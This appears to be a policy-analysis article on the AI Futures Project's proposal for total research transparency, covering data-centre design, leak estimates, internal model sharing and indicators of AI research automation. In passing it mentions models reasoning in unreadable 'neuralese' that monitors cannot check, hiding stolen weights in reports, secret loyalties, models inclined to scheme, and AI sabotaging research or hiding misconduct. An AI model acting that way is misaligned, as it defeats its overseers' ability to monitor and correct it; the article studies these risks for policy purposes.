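The plan separates the data centres that serve customers from those that develop new models. Inference data centres would run finished, approved models. Anyone could send them requests, but only verified answers could leave, so the models' weights would stay inside. All training and experiments would take place in research data centres. AI companies would still own and operate these, but on shared campuses where American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices would make sure that each company logged its work. The logs would go into three databases.

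| Database | What it would hold | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque internal | Model weights, records of models' internal activity, some training data and settings | No human, inside or outside the company |
| Transparent internal | Everything else, including code, prompts and AI systems' written reasoning | People on the research campus directly, and everyone else on request |
| Public | A record of all information entering or leaving the campus | Everyone |

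To protect the model weights, the connection out of a campus would carry only about one megabyte per second. People would bid for a share of it, and whatever they took out would also appear in the public database. The connection could carry about 86 gigabytes a day, enough for more than 100,000 novels, but a model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need all of it for about 23 days. A thief could still try to hide pieces of a model in ordinary-looking reports, but this would take weeks, and the reports would be public.

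Outsiders could also buy computing time on the campus and have the same access as a lab's own researchers. They could test a half-trained model, watch its pretraining loss fall, or have an AI system search the logs for them. This is much more access than OpenAI gives its outside evaluators.

### The alternatives, and what would leak

The AI Futures Project compared this policy with three others. Its main worry about publishing algorithms is that a project hidden from the agreement's inspectors could use them. For the policies that allow new training, the group guessed what share of algorithmic progress would leak.

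| Policy | What outsiders would learn | New training? | Share leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except weights and some data | Yes | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | What auditors report, with some redactions | Yes | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, because researchers and auditors stay on site and can't send information out | Yes | About 14% |
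| Shutdown | Nothing new, because large-scale AI research stops | No | Not applicable |

The group calls these figures very rough and says its members are not security experts. Even total transparency does not leak everything, because some progress consists of huge datasets, which are harder to pass on than an idea. Filtered transparency still leaks nearly half, because researchers go home with the ideas in their heads. If the guesses are about right, full publication gives a covert project roughly 1.4 times as much as the filtered version would. The group accepts this because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects.

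That judgement depends on how fast algorithms improve. On Reserve's podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, put the current gain in efficiency at very roughly tenfold a year. Five years at that rate would make algorithms 100,000 times as efficient. A hidden project with 0.1 percent of today's computing power could then do 100 times what all of today's computing power can do now. Publishing algorithms is therefore much safer if somebody also slows the discovery of new ones.

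### What outsiders might find

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, argued for this openness in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She says outsiders could learn which practices were frightening, and labs could then stop those practices. She draws on METR's Frontier Risk Report, for which four companies answered a questionnaire.

METR had to decide in advance what argument it wanted to make about risk, then ask questions obviously connected to it. It already worried about models reasoning in a form that people can't read, so it could ask whether any company's models did this, and all four companies said no. It couldn't make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail", which might have revealed a danger nobody had thought of. Lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the answers. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to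 checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner about unlocked doors.

Secrecy also kept METR from getting help with what it learned. During one exercise inside a company, a single METR employee spent three weeks hiding his progress from his manager. Once METR could discuss the Frontier Risk Report with more people, considerations came up that the small team had not raised.

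Cotra's experience is good evidence that outsiders miss things when they depend on a company's answers. She also expects that once experts agreed a practice was dangerous, it would be almost trivial to check whether a lab used it, and that researchers at rival labs would have the knowledge and motive to expose violations. Experts may find it harder to agree than she hopes. METR and Anthropic disagreed this autumn about the company's threshold for automated research, even though METR had access to Anthropic's private data.

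The AI Futures Project lists other benefits that depend less on agreement. Many more researchers could work on the safety of the newest models, which only a small fraction of qualified people can study now. A company or government would also find it much harder to train a secret loyalty into a model if anyone could trace how the model got its values.

### Models that reason in a form people can't read

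The group also argues that openness would weaken a lab's motive to do dangerous research. Its main example concerns models' written reasoning, which monitors can check because it is usually in ordinary language. A model might think more efficiently in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that it passes to itself. Many researchers would regret losing readable reasoning, but each lab has a reason to study neuralese in case a rival develops it first.

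If all research were public, a lab could see that no rival was making a serious attempt. It would also gain less by succeeding, because competitors could copy the method while the lab's own models became harder to monitor. In the formula for a lab's decision, publication would raise p and lower G. The group doubts that government audits alone would have these effects, because a lab could still keep a useful kind of neuralese secret from its competitors and would then want to persuade the auditors that it was safe.

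How far G falls depends on how quickly rivals can catch up. Suppose, using invented figures, that a method costs a lab $600m to develop and earns it an extra $100m for each month that no rival can use the method.

| Case | Months alone | Extra income | Result after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret method | 12 | $1.2bn | $600m gain |
| Public method that rivals adopt quickly | 1 | $100m | $500m loss |
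| Public method that requires a new training run | 8 | $800m | $200m gain |

The group's argument holds in the middle row, but a rival that can read published code in a day may need months and a great deal of computing power to train a model with it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement similarly objected that the group had overlooked the advantage of moving first.

Researchers also want credit for their discoveries. Nevin Freeman, who hosts the Reserve podcast, suggested that publication might even speed up research, since DeepMind and OpenAI once let their scientists publish freely to attract them. The wish to publish made it harder for biologists in the 1970s to break the pause in secret, but in AI it could give people a reason to keep making discoveries that earn their employers nothing. Dean found Freeman's argument plausible and said that the "load-bearing part" of the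 slowdown would have to come from regulation.

Openness could do more harm than secrecy if a dangerous method is easy to copy. Suppose that under secrecy there is a 50 percent chance that one of five labs develops neuralese and keeps it to itself. Publication cuts the chance to 20 percent, but all five labs adopt the method if one develops it. The expected number of labs using it doubles, from 0.5 to 1. Developers might also use a published method to improve models whose weights are already free to download, and nobody could recall those models. To prevent this, a regulator would have to ban the method before others had copied it.

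### Who could forbid a method

Plan A does give governments that power. It centres on a binding agreement under which the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI, limit how fast algorithms improve and check each other's compliance. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave buying time as the plan's first principle and total research transparency as its second. Most American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and most Chinese ones in Canada, within America's. If the deal collapsed, each country would have to destroy its own chips or risk losing them to the other.

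The authors therefore present openness as a way to get better limits, not as a replacement for them. The experts who know most about a lab's newest work are usually its employees, who have a conflict of interest when they advise a regulator. With public records, independent experts could check the lab's safety claims. Courts could also see whether a regulator was punishing a company unfairly, which would be some protection against political misuse of approval powers.

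A commenter who had only skimmed Plan A thought it meant watching the labs and applying "strong pressure" when they did something alarming. The commenter called this "not much of a plan" and wanted a ban on new models. This misreads Plan A, but it is a fair objection to adopting Plan A's openness without its treaty. A lab could publish frightening results, put up with the criticism and carry on. A Plan A author replied that they took the idea of a shutdown seriously and that it might even be better than Plan A.

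The plan gives much less detail about how governments would decide what to ban. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning while people use them. Labs test models before release, so a model that gained abilities afterwards would undermine those tests. Other companies and non-profits quickly notice the result. Chinese regulators consider it acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

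*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, points out that international agreements normally include a procedure for settling disputes. Without one, both governments may be unwilling to put their data centres within each other's reach. One of the plan's authors replied that they would welcome a better procedure but that even their loose arrangement would improve on the present. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the two governments would sign.

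Another commenter doubted that regulators could act fast enough, and gave a hypothetical example. An Indian company publishes too little about a training method that makes its models smarter. Academics alert the American regulator, which has 200 staff and many unrelated complaints. By the time its talks with India make progress, European and American companies have adopted similar methods. No disaster has followed, so nobody wants a diplomatic fight. A month later, tests suggest that the method may be making models more inclined to scheme against people.

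The story is fiction, but OpenAI made a similar mistake with the warning it had in May. Publishing the logs would have let other people notice the warning, though they would have had to find it among an enormous number of records. The commenter guessed that regulating algorithms could at most halve the speed of progress. The commenter preferred to dismantle the factories and machines that make AI chips, because governments are better at controlling physical objects.

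### The price of openness

The AI Futures Project admits that its policy could encourage "safety theater". A lab that had to publish everything might avoid studying its models' misbehaviour because it could no longer hide embarrassing results. The group also expects leading labs and much of the US executive branch to oppose the policy. Cotra calls it "a very tall order", because labs would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She thinks the world will probably have to settle for a more limited system of outside auditors.

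Governments also couldn't take back anything already published. The commenter who wanted a ban on new models proposed almost the opposite, with security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI knowledge. Free publication has driven much of AI's progress, including the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, so secrecy might slow the field more than openness would. But secrecy would leave the public unable to judge the risks, and governments that shared a secret algorithm could each run it without telling the others.

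The proposal would also reduce privacy, more through the monitoring of data centres than through publishing research. *Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that governments could read most of what people and businesses ask AI systems, because the plan limits how much computing can run without keeping records. An author replied that the plan would still work fairly well if it allowed far more private use.

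### Sharing internal models with rivals

A narrower proposal, internal model transparency, would let labs keep their methods secret. But once a lab began using a model internally, it would have to offer that model to researchers at other labs.

Suppose Anthropic has the best model for programming and Google DeepMind the best one for science. Anthropic can use its model to speed up its research and eventually overtake DeepMind in science. If DeepMind could use the same programming model, it could combine that model with its own scientific data and stay ahead. Anthropic would then gain less from automating AI research, and each lab would be tempted to let another pay for the next programming model. Rivals' safety teams could also test models that a lab never intended to sell, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

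Equal access to models would be easier to enforce than total transparency, since inspectors would mainly check that outsiders got the same model as the lab's staff. A lab might still charge outsiders absurd prices or quietly give them a weaker version. It would also still want strong programming models, because customers pay for them. The idea's proponent concedes that it would probably speed up AI in the short term by helping weaker labs catch up, and it would give more people access to potentially dangerous models.

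Labs are unlikely to make almost all their frontier research public voluntarily. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models after OpenAI staff used Anthropic's programming tool shortly before the release of GPT-5.

### Measuring how far AI has automated research

Labs could instead disclose information about their internal models without sharing them. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock and Mehta (2026) want companies to report what such models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who oversees them.

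These reports could also track how much of the research AI is doing. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 indicators of this automation and its effects. They are particularly interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) add the gap between a lab's internal and public models. The table lists some indicators from both reports.

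| Indicator | What it might reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computing as a share of research spending | AI replacing researchers, if the share rises | Chip prices also affect it |
| Number of researchers | Fewer people to check AI's work, if it falls | Companies may sideline staff long before they cut jobs |
| Actions AI may take without human approval | How far a lab lets AI act alone | Every team must keep its list current |
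| Defects in AI's code and analysis | Whether human checks are keeping up | Collecting the data takes a lot of work |
| Attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misconduct | A growing need for oversight | Labs must define and detect them |
| Gap between internal and public models | A lab keeping its best models for its own research | Outsiders depend on the company to report it |

No single indicator is reliable. If a lab's spending on computing rises from $8bn to $18bn while staff costs stay at $2bn, computing's share of the total goes from 80 to 90 percent, but the lab may just be training larger models. Combinations of indicators are more useful. For example, Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if AI took part in more of a lab's important decisions while its work contained more defects.

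Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. Legislators could learn from totals that automation was spreading quickly, but totals, like California's anonymous incident summaries, would do little to help the public pressure a particular company.

Toner and colleagues describe the information companies release voluntarily as patchy, but they also see a risk in compulsory reporting. Some workshop participants with government experience said labs were willing to share information with officials informally. A strict legal duty to report could give company lawyers more control over what staff say, and the required figures might soon be out of date.

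ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that labs confidentially tell the federal government how far they have automated their research. If other safeguards failed to prevent a serious threat to the public, the government could go to court to halt a model's development, internal use or release. A judge might then have to decide how dangerous the automation was, and experts may not agree on that even with good data. At Toner's workshop, some participants expected AI progress to accelerate and others expected it to level off. Their assumptions about how AI research works were so different that the same figures might not change either group's mind.
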